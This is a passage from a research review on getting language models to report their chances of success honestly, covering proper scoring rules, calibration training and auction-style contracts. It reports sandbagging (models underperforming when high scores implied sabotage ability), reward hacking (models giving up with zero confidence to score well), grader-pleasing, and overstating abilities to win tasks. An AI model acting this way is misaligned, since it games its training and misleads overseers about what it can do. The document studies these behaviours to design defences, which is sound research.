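Moon's small models largely ignored the payoffs in their prompts, and larger models can too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered ten models 1 point for a correct answer to a very hard exam question, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% in the tests with penalties of 10 or more, and its decisions matched what its confidence implied only 26% of the time. Stated confidence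 hardly changed with the penalty either, but the models had nothing to gain from changing it.

The difference may come from how the payoff is attached. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found little effect from incentives that only restate a goal the model already has, such as a line about how someone will measure its performance, but a larger effect from incentives that changed the task's reward structure. Both confidence experiments used the second kind, since the payoff depended directly on the number the model chose. A test that only adds "your accuracy is being graded" to a prompt could therefore show no distortion in a model that would distort its reports substantially in a real market.

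Models can also respond strongly to changes in payoffs that shouldn't matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying every payoff in a game by the same factor changed how often models cooperated, by as much as 64 percentage points for Grok, even though this changed only the units and no one's interests. The five models shifted in different and often opposite directions. This suggests a simple extra check for any experiment of this kind: rescaling all the payoffs together. If the reports change as much as they did when the stakes were introduced, the model is probably reacting to how the numbers look rather than to the incentives.

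Arghal and colleagues also tested only one model, and Zhou and colleagues only three. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), gpt-oss-120b won the largest share of the work by aggressively underbidding, while Gemini-2.5 invested in training to build its reputation. The one model in the fixed-belief experiment may therefore be unusually competitive, and its 56% is a poor estimate for other models.

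### Distortion learned in training

Neither study trained a model under the incentive it described, though a lasting habit of overclaiming would most likely form during training. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training rewards high stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) examined reward models, the systems that grade answers when developers train on human preferences. Every reward model tested tended to score the same answer higher when it was given with high confidence than with low confidence. This is close to a fixed-belief test of the grader, because the answer stays the same and only the stated confidence changes.

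Researchers disagree about whether rewarding models for correctness alone makes them overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses this way. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with several methods and found that imitating correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning made calibration worse. But in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models were about as overconfident after reinforcement learning as before it, which suggests that the training does not fix overconfidence but may not cause it either.

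Even when honest reports score best, the reward can also push errors in one direction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards that penalize overconfidence more with rewards that penalize underconfidence more. In one of them, a model that reports confidence *r* receives *r* for a correct answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest average reward by reporting 70%. Reporting 90% lowers that average by 0.13, nearly three times the 0.05 reduction from reporting 50%. Models trained on rewards like this tended to be less confident than models trained on rewards that penalize underconfidence more.

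All these results concern rewards for being right or for sounding sure, so they don't show what happens when training rewards a model for being chosen for work. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward only one of them for being chosen, and then compare both copies' reports with the chance of success stated in the prompt.

### Reasons to claim less

Models rarely under-reported their abilities in the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, but a low report almost never benefited them in that game. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether models understate their abilities, and Arghal and colleagues call it uninformative.

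The closest evidence comes from an experiment on task performance. *Propensities Please* (2026) presented ordinary data-analysis questions with a note that high scores would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Models underperformed on 43% of the questions, and on 96% after fine-tuning on synthetic documents that taught them the evaluation had real consequences. If believing in the stakes affects self-reports in the same way, experiments that only describe the stakes in the prompt will underestimate the distortion. But this experiment measured only deliberate failure on questions, which is different from reporting low ability.

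Under-reporting is also harder to study on real tasks. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a version of this for claims about telling two inputs apart. A suitable test will expose a model that falsely claims this ability, but no test of behaviour can expose a model that falsely denies it, because the model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability.

Telling the model its chance of success avoids the problem, because the experimenter sets the true value instead of having to discover it. The prompt could tell a model that it has an 85% chance of completing a set of hacking exercises and that any report above 50% will bring restrictions on its use. A second prompt would state the same chance but attach no consequence to the report. The difference between the two average reports would directly measure under-reporting. Replacing the restrictions with a fee for reports above 50%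 would show whether the same model also over-reports.

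## Paying for accurate reports with proper scoring rules

The most direct remedy for distorted reports is to reward accuracy. A scoring rule assigns a score to a report *r* once the outcome *y* is known. The rule is *proper* if a model that believes its chance of success is *p* expects the highest score from reporting *r* = *p*. The score can determine money for the company that runs the model, points described in a prompt, or reward during training. Most of the evidence comes from training. A proper rule guarantees that honest reporting is the model's best choice only if the model gains nothing else from its report, so further safeguards are needed when the report also helps the model win the task.

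### Why squared error rewards honesty

Under the Brier loss, (*r* − *y*)², a model loses (1 − *r*)² if it succeeds and *r*² if it fails. Its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The report doesn't affect the last term. The first term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the smallest expected loss. A misstatement of size *d* in either direction adds *d*².

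Many other rules have this property. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) traces the general result to Savage, who showed in 1971 that proper rules correspond to convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. Let *G*(*p*) be the payment an honest reporter with belief *p* expects. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line in *p*. Under a proper rule, honest reporting gives the highest expected payment at every *p*, so *G* is the upper edge of these lines and is therefore convex.

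The construction also runs the other way. Take any smooth convex *G*, draw the line that touches it at *r*, and pay the line's height at 1 after a success and its height at 0 after a failure:

success: *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*)  
failure: *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*)

Here *G*′(*r*) is the slope at *r*. If a reporter believes *p* but states *r*, their expected score is the height at *p* of the line that touches the curve at *r*. That line never rises above the curve, and the line for an honest report meets the curve at *p*, so no other report has a higher expected score. Starting from *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p* gives the scores −(1 − *r*)² and −*r*², the negative of the Brier loss. If the curve has no straight stretches, the honest report is the only best one, and the rule is *strictly* proper.

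The logarithmic rule, also strictly proper, charges −ln *r* after a success and −ln(1 − *r*) after a failure. A linear rule, which charges the plain distance between *r* and *y*, looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. The expected losses for a model with *p* = 0.7 are:

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
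| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

The expected linear loss is 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3*r* = 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which falls as *r* rises, so the best report is 1. For any belief below one half, the best report is 0. The linear rule therefore reveals only whether the model thinks success is more likely than failure.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes a linear rule as strictly proper. For a question with *k* options, the rule adds *r* − 1/*k* points for a right answer and subtracts the same number for a wrong one, where *r* is the model's reported confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is (2*p* − 1)(*r* − 1/*k*). With four options and *p* = 0.7, an honest report scores 0.18 on average, while reporting 0.99, the highest confidence the game allows, scores 0.30.

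The mistake made little difference in their experiment. Models played 50 scored rounds, then read a record of the game before answering new questions. The logarithmic and linear versions differed by only 0.011 in average calibration error. But the models were not trained, and the record included explicit feedback on whether the model had been overconfident, so the model could correct itself without working out which report would score best. Much of the method's benefit also came from an instruction to think step by step, which by itself cut the calibration error from 0.311 to 0.166. The game record alone cut it to 0.279, and the two together cut it to 0.130.

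### Failing on purpose earns a perfect score

A model that succeeds with probability *p* and reports *p* honestly still has an expected Brier loss of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21 at *p* = 0.7. It can't lower this loss by changing its report alone, but it can by changing *p*. If it fails on purpose and reports 0, its loss is zero. A score based only on the report's accuracy therefore gives a better score to a guaranteed failure than to an honest attempt that might succeed.

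Models do learn this strategy in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on the Brier loss alone. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, fell from 63% to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues got near-zero accuracy on all four of their datasets when they trained on either the Brier or the logarithmic score alone.

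One solution is to use the score to train the model's report but not its attempt at the task. *ConfTuner* does this by scoring only the probabilities the model gives to the possible confidence numbers. If the model gives probability *qᵢ* to stating *i*%, its loss is the sum of *qᵢ*(*i*/100 − *y*)² over all *i*, where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, the expected loss is the average of (*i*/100 − *p*)², weighted by *qᵢ*, plus *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when the model gives all its probability to the number nearest *p*. Damani and colleagues tried something similar, applying the Brier reward only to the text after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62%, and calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.08.

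### Paying for success as well

The other solution is to reward success along with accuracy. Damani and colleagues use

reward = *y* − (*r* − *y*)²

The added *y* doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still best, and a misstatement of size *d* still lowers the expected score by *d*². The expected score for an honest report is now *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². At *p* = 0.7 that is 0.49, while failing on purpose and reporting 0 scores 0. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model always gains by improving its chances.

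For a fixed report *r*, the reward is 1 − (1 − *r*)² for success and −*r*² for failure, a difference of 2*r*, which is never negative. Damani and colleagues prove the general requirement that, when a reward combines a success bonus with a proper score, success must be rewarded at least as much as failure at every possible report. A large enough bonus meets this requirement for any score with bounded losses.

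The logarithmic loss is unbounded. With a bonus of 1, the model receives 1 + ln *r* for success and ln(1 − *r*) for failure, so failure earns a higher reward whenever *r* is below about 0.27. At *p* = 0.5, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. The model does better by deliberately failing and reporting 0, for a reward of 0. This holds up to *p* ≈ 0.65.

The weight on accuracy also affects whether the model has an incentive to try. Suppose a developer doubles the accuracy penalty to improve calibration, making the reward *y* − 2(*r* − *y*)². The expected reward for trying and reporting honestly is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. Giving up and reporting *r* = 0 earns zero, so the model would get a higher expected reward by giving up on every task it is more likely to fail than to solve.

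Whether models exploit this depends on the tasks. In a guessing game that Damani and colleagues designed to be very uncertain, a model trained with the logarithmic version gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, while the Brier version got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version showed no such collapse and cost less than three points of accuracy. Tan and colleagues later found the problem on ordinary datasets. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, and on a variant of HotpotQA with some source passages removed. Accuracy after training was:

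| Reward | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, medium | HotpotQA variant, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| *y* − (*r* − *y*)² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| *y* − 2(*r* − *y*)² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| *y* minus the logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, as we would expect if it gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might welcome that reply, but it also means the model has stopped attempting questions it would sometimes get right. A logarithmic score with about a fifth of the weight caused no such loss of accuracy.

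A reward can meet the theoretical condition and still train a model poorly. The reward described earlier that gives *r* for a correct answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one meets the condition, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33%, possibly because the model gains little from improving on tasks it usually fails. The combined Brier reward has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under correctness alone. Increasing the bonus for a correct answer from 1 to 2 would raise that 0.03 to 0.13 without changing the best report.

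### What the combined reward measures

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from a different starting point. Each user has a threshold *t* and accepts an answer only if the stated confidence *r* is at least *t*. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a rejected answer earns 2*t* − 1. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those with thresholds below *r* accept the answer and contribute *r* or −*r* to the average payoff. Those with thresholds above *r* reject it and contribute *r* − *r*². The average payoff is therefore 2*r* − *r*² for a right answer and −*r*² for a wrong one, which equals the reward *y* − (*r* − *y*)².

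Wu and colleagues first tried stating a threshold in each prompt and training the model to answer or abstain accordingly, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. Moon found the same insensitivity in models without this training, so it seems safer to ask for a number and apply the threshold afterwards.

### What training has achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with the combined reward. They tested both versions on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, which covered general knowledge, science and mathematics.

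| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | Combined | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness alone gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90%, so its reports didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced the calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra reasoning. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy unchanged at about 73%. For the newer Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

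A principal could instead train a second model to predict whether the first will be right. Damani and colleagues' best predictor had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, almost as low as that of the model trained with the combined reward. On the other datasets it separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.58, and it requires running two models.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Compared with training for correctness alone, the combined reward raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.90 and cut a smoothed version of the calibration error from 0.56 to 0.18. Accuracy was 40%, slightly higher than before. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems but had an AUROC of only 0.71, so a weak model can evidently learn to judge its own answers better than a much stronger one does.

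The choice of scoring rule may affect the accuracy of the confidence numbers more than how well they rank tasks. Hathidara trained an online-shopping agent with six different rewards for confidence, including an improper linear one, and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to tell apart. But AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so the linear rule could push them all towards 0 or 1 without changing it much. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that depend on a model's confidence across several questions at once. With these rewards, removing the Brier reward made little difference or even helped.

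The models in these experiments were all small, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The derivations apply to a model of any size, but a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in a reward.

### New tasks, and reports made before an attempt

The benefits carry over to new tasks, though not fully. Damani and colleagues found that discrimination was almost as good on the new datasets as on HotpotQA, but calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.03. ConfTuner shows a similar gap. After training on HotpotQA, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on that dataset and from 0.23 to 0.13 on average across four others. Ministral's fell from 0.68 to 0.10 on HotpotQA and from 0.38 to 0.21 on the others. Qwen's fell less on both, from 0.63 to 0.42 and from 0.31 to 0.25.

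The hardest test was Wu and colleagues' move from mathematics to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Their small model got only 6% of these right. Training cut its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, but the model still badly overstated its chances of being right. A principal who used such a model for a new kind of work could trust the order of its reported probabilities more than their values, and would need results from that work to correct the values.

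For capability self-reports, a bigger gap in the evidence is that Damani and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and ConfTuner all have the model state its confidence after it answers. Barkan and colleagues note that researchers have studied confidence before an attempt much less. It isn't clear how much training on finished answers improves forecasts, since a model making a forecast has no answer to check for mistakes.

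*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows that simple predictors can estimate a model's chance of success on mathematics and coding problems from its internal activity before it writes anything. The model therefore already has the information for a useful forecast, and training only has to get the model to report it.

Hathidara's experiments come closest to doing this. With each action, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B estimated how likely it was to complete the whole task, and training scored every estimate against the final outcome. In a simulated household, this training cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for using the right format. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able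 to tell which attempts at the same task would succeed.

To keep reports from bunching at 0 and 1, one version of that training added 0.4*r*(1 − *r*) to the Brier reward. With this term, a model with *p* = 0.7 gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.64, and a model with *p* = 0.9 by reporting 0.79. Any extra term that depends on the report moves the best report away from the truth, even if it is only meant to stabilize training.

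Asking for the report first also changes the model's incentive to try. Once the model has stated *r*, it earns 2*r* more from the combined reward by succeeding than by failing. A model that has stated 5% therefore gains only 0.10 by succeeding, and under the logarithmic version, a model that has stated 20% earns 0.39 more by failing. A larger success bonus fixes both problems without affecting honesty, provided the model has no outside reason to fail.

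### Reporters who dislike risk

All these derivations assume that the reporter cares only about its average payment. Liu and Saona give an example in which caution leads the reporter to misreport. A principal pays 100[1 − (*r* − *y*)²] to a reporter who believes that success has a 75% chance. An honest report pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious reporter reports 50% for the certain 75, and a less cautious one moves its report part of the way towards 50%.

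This could affect language models, since Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was risk-averse in accepting coding contracts. A company whose income depends on the score may also be risk-averse. The concern is smaller when the score is a training reward, because standard reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest average reward and gives no extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes.

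If the principal knows how cautious the reporter is, it can adjust the payments so that honesty is best again. Liu and Saona work this out for a reporter whose satisfaction from a payment *z* is −e^(−*θz*), where a larger *θ* means more caution. One rule that fits their result pays −(1/*θ*) ln[1 + (*r* − *y*)²]. The reporter's satisfaction is then −1 − (*r* − *y*)², so it maximizes its average satisfaction by minimizing the expected Brier loss, which it does by reporting honestly.

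A principal rarely knows *θ*. Liu and Saona prove that only two kinds of fixed-payment rule can be proper for every *θ*. One ignores the report. The other pays one amount if the outcome reported as likelier occurs and a smaller amount if it doesn't, except possibly when the report is completely certain. Neither kind reveals more than which side of 50% the belief is on. To elicit an exact probability, the principal can reward the reporter with a chance at a fixed prize, an approach Liu and Saona credit to earlier work. Suppose the reporter wins $100 with probability 1 − (*r* − *y*)². In the example above, an honest report gives it an 81.25% chance of winning, and a report of 50% gives it 75%. Since the reporter either wins the $100 or gets nothing, even a very cautious one prefers the higher chance.

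Shading under the Brier rule is also fairly easy to correct afterwards. If the reporter's caution is steady, its reports still rise with its beliefs, so the principal can convert the reports back to beliefs with a table like the one Jiang and colleagues built for overconfidence.

### Learning to please the grader

A more serious objection is that training on a score may teach a model to give whatever number it predicts the grader will reward. While the grader rewards accuracy, that model gives the same numbers as an honest one. Højmark and colleagues argue that the habit is hard to train away, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalize. Adding more varied tasks may not help, since the same strategy works on those too.

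The two models would behave differently if they believed that the grader had started to reward something else, such as high confidence. The o3 experiment described earlier showed this kind of dependence for promises. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. Changing what it believed about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. They didn't test stated probabilities, and the o3 versions had received no safety training, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to a model trained for calibration. Researchers could test whether such a model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards by giving it documents about a grader that rewards high confidence and giving a copy of the model documents about one that rewards accuracy.

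Under a proper scoring rule, a model that wants to please the grader does best by reporting accurately. If the principal keeps scoring reports against real outcomes after training, a model that cares only about its score still has a reason to report honestly. That reason disappears if the model thinks nobody is checking, or if it expects to gain more from overstating its capabilities than it loses in score.

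This method also depends on the grader judging the outcome correctly. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every correct program and 20% of faulty ones. A model with a 50% chance of writing a correct program has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% chance of passing, and the score rewards it for reporting 60%. That report accurately forecasts whether the checker will accept the program, but it overstates the chance that the program works by ten percentage points. Damani and colleagues reduced this problem by restricting their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly. Few of the long tasks people give to agents are as easy to check.

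## Removing the gain from being chosen

Even under a proper scoring rule, a model can benefit from misreporting its capability if its report also decides who gets the task. A slightly inaccurate report lowers the model's expected score only a little, and the model may gain more than that from being chosen.

Suppose a principal gives a task to any model that reports at least a 0.65 chance of success. One model estimates its chance at 0.60, and getting the task is worth *b* = 0.05 to it, in the same units as its score. The score is the Brier loss multiplied by a weight *η*, here 1. If the model reports 0.65, it overstates its chance by *d* = 0.05, which raises its loss by *ηd*² = 0.0025 on average. Its net gain from misreporting is therefore 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475.

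A model gains by crossing a cutoff whenever the benefit *b* exceeds the penalty *ηd*². Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite weight *η* prevents this, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the distance *d* to the cutoff while the benefit stays the same. In the example, every model with a belief between about 0.43 and 0.65 gains by claiming 0.65. Deterring a model at 0.60 would take a weight above 20, and deterring one at 0.64 would take a weight above 500. Tan and colleagues found that doubling the weight without raising the bonus for success taught a small model to give up on hard questions.

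A principal who knows *b* could raise the cutoff instead. At about 0.87, only models with beliefs above 0.65 would gain by exaggerating enough to reach it. The right models would then get the task, but they would do so by overstating their chances, and an honest model at 0.70 would lose out. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, points out that second-guessing reports this way generally leaves the principal unsure what the reporter believes, and proposes a payment that makes honesty worthwhile again.

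### Subtracting the benefit

In Boutilier's running example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the mayor to choose the hall. The remedy is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The deduction cancels the gain, so the forecaster is left with only the score and maximizes its expected value by forecasting honestly.

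The same payment works for the model whose belief is 0.60. Here the score is 1 − (*r* − *y*)², so a higher score is better.

| Report | Gets the task | Benefit | Deduction | Expected score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.7600 | **0.7600** |
| 0.65 | Yes | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.7575 | 0.7575 |

Without the deduction, the second row would total 0.8075 and the model would over-report.

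Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy has this form. The principal can pick any proper score but must still make the deduction. It doesn't have to announce its cutoff, because it can promise to deduct whatever its decision is worth to the model. Hiding the cutoff without making the deduction weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

Nobody sees whether a model would have succeeded at a task it didn't get, whereas a rain forecast can be checked whatever the mayor decides. The principal therefore has to let some models it didn't choose attempt the task anyway, which is one use of the audits in the next section.

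Unlike a weather forecaster, a model can also change the outcome it predicts, by failing on purpose. If a company earns $10 for each success, the deduction takes back the $10 and leaves only the score as a reason to do the work well. A winner that reported less than a 0.5 chance of success then scores better by failing. The success bonus described earlier would fix this, but the principal would have to offer it to losing models on their audited attempts too, because a bonus that only winners could earn would give models a new reason to over-report.

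The method can also be expensive when companies can decline to take part. Suppose winning is worth $10 to each of 20 companies, and each thinks it might get the task even if it reports nothing. To ensure they all take part, the principal must leave each company at least as well off as if it had won, so it must pay about $10 to each of the 19 losers. Boutilier therefore recommends the method when the reporter's stake is small compared with the principal's, their interests already match, or the principal can require the reporter to answer. A developer can require its own model to answer, because it can deduct from the model's training reward without the model's agreement.

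### When the benefit is only roughly known

A principal knows the exact benefit of being chosen if that benefit is a fee the principal pays or a training reward it sets. It can only guess what a task is worth to a company that wants the publicity, or to a model that acquired its own goal in training.

Boutilier shows that if the principal can place each benefit within a range of width *δ*, a reporter can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting. The worst case arises when the principal underestimates what the reporter gains from the decision it wants and overestimates what it gains from the other one. If the principal always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle, the limit falls to *δ*.

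These limits also cap the size of the misreport. Under a Brier score with weight *η*, a misreport of size *d* incurs an expected penalty of *ηd*², so the model can't gain from a misreport larger than √(2*δ*/*η*), or √(*δ*/*η*) with the consistent estimate. For *δ* = 0.01 and *η* = 1, the caps are 0.14 and 0.10. Halving either cap requires knowing the benefit four times as precisely.

In the running example, suppose winning is really worth 0.055 and the principal subtracts 0.05. The remaining 0.005 still lets the model gain by exaggerating by up to 7 percentage points, compared with 23 points if nothing were subtracted. Removing nine tenths of the benefit therefore reduces the largest exaggeration that benefits the model by only about two thirds. If the principal subtracts too much, winning becomes a small net loss, and a model just above the cutoff gains by under-reporting.

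A small misreport does the principal little damage because it changes only close decisions. Suppose success at the task is worth $100, and the principal sets the cutoff at 0.65 because its alternative yields $65 on average. A model with a 0.58 chance of success that claims 0.65 costs the principal $7 on average. Boutilier uses this to argue that penalties need to be steep only near the cutoff, and steepest where a wrong decision costs the most.

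Boutilier also suggests choosing partly at random, so that a slightly higher report only slightly raises the chance of winning. This removes the jump at the cutoff, but under a plain Brier score the model still gains by exaggerating somewhat. If each extra point of confidence adds *s* points to the chance of winning, the model's best report is *p* + *bs*/(2*η*). With *b* = 0.05, *η* = 1 and *s* = 2, that report is 5 points too high. Choosing partly at random also means the principal sometimes knowingly gives the task to a worse model.

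### Paying by result

The fixed-payment scheme at the start of this report failed because the winner kept its prize whatever it had claimed. The type of auction economists usually recommend doesn't fix this. It pays the winner for the value it adds compared with the next-best bidder. Suppose a task is worth $100, attempting it costs nothing, and agents A and B have a 0.8 and a 0.6 chance of success. If both are honest, A receives the $80 − $60 = $20 it adds. But the auction calculates the $80 from A's own claim, so A can double its payment to $40 by claiming that it is certain to succeed.

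Porter and colleagues replace the winner's claim with the actual result. If the task is worth *V* and the runner-up claims *r*₂, the winner receives

*V* · *y* − *V* · *r*₂

and everyone else receives nothing. The winner thus collects the full value of a success but always pays what the runner-up would have been expected to produce. When both agents are honest, A's contract pays it $40 if it succeeds and charges it $60 if it fails.

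| | Winner's payment after success | Winner's payment after failure | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, so A wins | $40 | −$60 | $20 | $0 |
| B claims 0.9, so B wins | $20 | −$80 | $0 | −$20 |

If B claims 0.9, it takes on a contract priced for a more capable model. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × $20 − 0.4 × $80 = −$20, so it does better by reporting truthfully and not being chosen.

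An agent's own report affects whether it wins but not the terms it gets. Winning is worth *V*(*p* − *r*₂) on average, which is positive only if the agent's real chance of success, *p*, is higher than the runner-up's claim, *r*₂. An honest report wins in exactly those cases, so no other report can do better, whatever its rivals claim. Economists call this *incentive-compatible*. The contract also gives the winner a strong reason to try, since success always leaves it $100 better off than failure.

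The principal ends up with $60 after either a success or a failure. After a success it keeps $100 − $40, and after a failure it collects $60 from A. A carries all the risk, and the principal is as well off as if it had hired B for free and were guaranteed B's average result.

When attempts cost money, the principal picks the agent with the highest expected value after costs and charges it the highest such value among the other agents. Porter and colleagues give an example with a task worth 210. One agent always succeeds at a cost of 100, so its net value is 110. Another succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 60, so its net value is 129 and it is chosen. It receives 100 (210 minus 110) after a success and owes 110 after a failure, so its average profit is 19.

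The contract identifies the best agent but not how good it is. A gets the same terms whether it claims 0.61, 0.8 or 1, as long as its claim is higher than B's. A principal can therefore use the claims to assign the task, but not to decide how closely to supervise the work.

### Tasks that depend on one another

For a single task, or several independent ones, Porter and colleagues' scheme meets four aims. Each agent does best by being honest, whatever the other agents do, no honest agent expects to lose by taking part, the principal doesn't expect to lose either, and the work goes where it creates the most value. They prove that no scheme can meet all four aims when the value of one task depends on another, even with only two agents and two tasks.

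Suppose a program is worth $300 if both halves work and nothing otherwise. One agent can write the first half and another the second, each without fail and at no cost. If either agent were missing, the principal would have nothing, so each agent adds $300 and is paid that amount. The principal therefore pays $600 for a program worth $300. The other three aims remain achievable if the principal can accept such losses.

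AI agents often work in sequence, which causes a different problem because an agent that can start only after another has finished depends on that agent's real ability, not the ability it claimed. Porter and colleagues describe an agent whose predecessor claims a 50% chance of success but always fails. The second agent loses 2 units every time it reports honestly, and would lose nothing if it falsely claimed to be incapable. Sequences alone make the four aims incompatible. When the tasks are also worth more together than apart, the principal cannot make honesty best regardless of what the others do, even if it accepts losses. It can at most make honesty best for each agent provided that everyone else is honest.

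The four aims become compatible again, in this weaker sense, if the principal can check costs afterwards. The principal then reimburses each agent's actual costs and gives every agent a small fixed share of the total gain. This may suit AI agents fairly well, since a principal that runs them on its own machines can measure the computation they use. But a small share gives each agent only a small incentive to report truthfully. In the $100 task, B's false claim of 0.9 lowers the average total gain from $80 to $60, so with a 1% share B loses only 20 cents. Any outside gain above 20 cents would make the lie worthwhile.

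### Combining the deduction and the contract

The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, joins Boutilier's deduction to a contract like Porter and colleagues'. They designed it for contests like the one described earlier, in which six agents competed for two places on each search query. Each agent receives

−*G* + *xy* − *c* + *ηS*(*r*, *y*)

*G* is the agent's allocation benefit, which the mechanism subtracts as Boutilier proposed. The next term, *xy*, pays the agent for what it delivers, where *x* is the value of the place it won (zero if it lost) and *y* is the outcome. The *pivot charge*, *c*, is the value the others lose because the agent takes part. The mechanism calculates it as the others' claimed value in the best allocation without the agent, minus their claimed value in the actual allocation. The last term is a proper score. The principal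 checks only a random sample of outcomes and scales up the two terms that depend on them, so their averages stay the same.

If there is one place worth 1 and the runner-up claims 0.6, the middle two terms come to *y* − 0.6, which is Porter and colleagues' contract for a task worth 1. That contract pays the same for many different reports, and the score breaks the tie. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, an agent with a belief of 0.165 would have earned the same for any report from 0.01 to 0.36 without the score, but with the score, 0.165 was the only best report.

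The deduction and the score alone (compensated scoring) are enough to make honesty best, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The contract increases the expected loss from a lie that changes the allocation. If the earlier model with a belief of 0.60 overtakes an agent that claims 0.65 and would otherwise get the place, it expects to lose 0.0025 under compensated scoring. Under the pivot mechanism, it also pays 0.65 for a place where it expects to deliver 0.60, so its expected loss is 0.0525, or 21 times as much.

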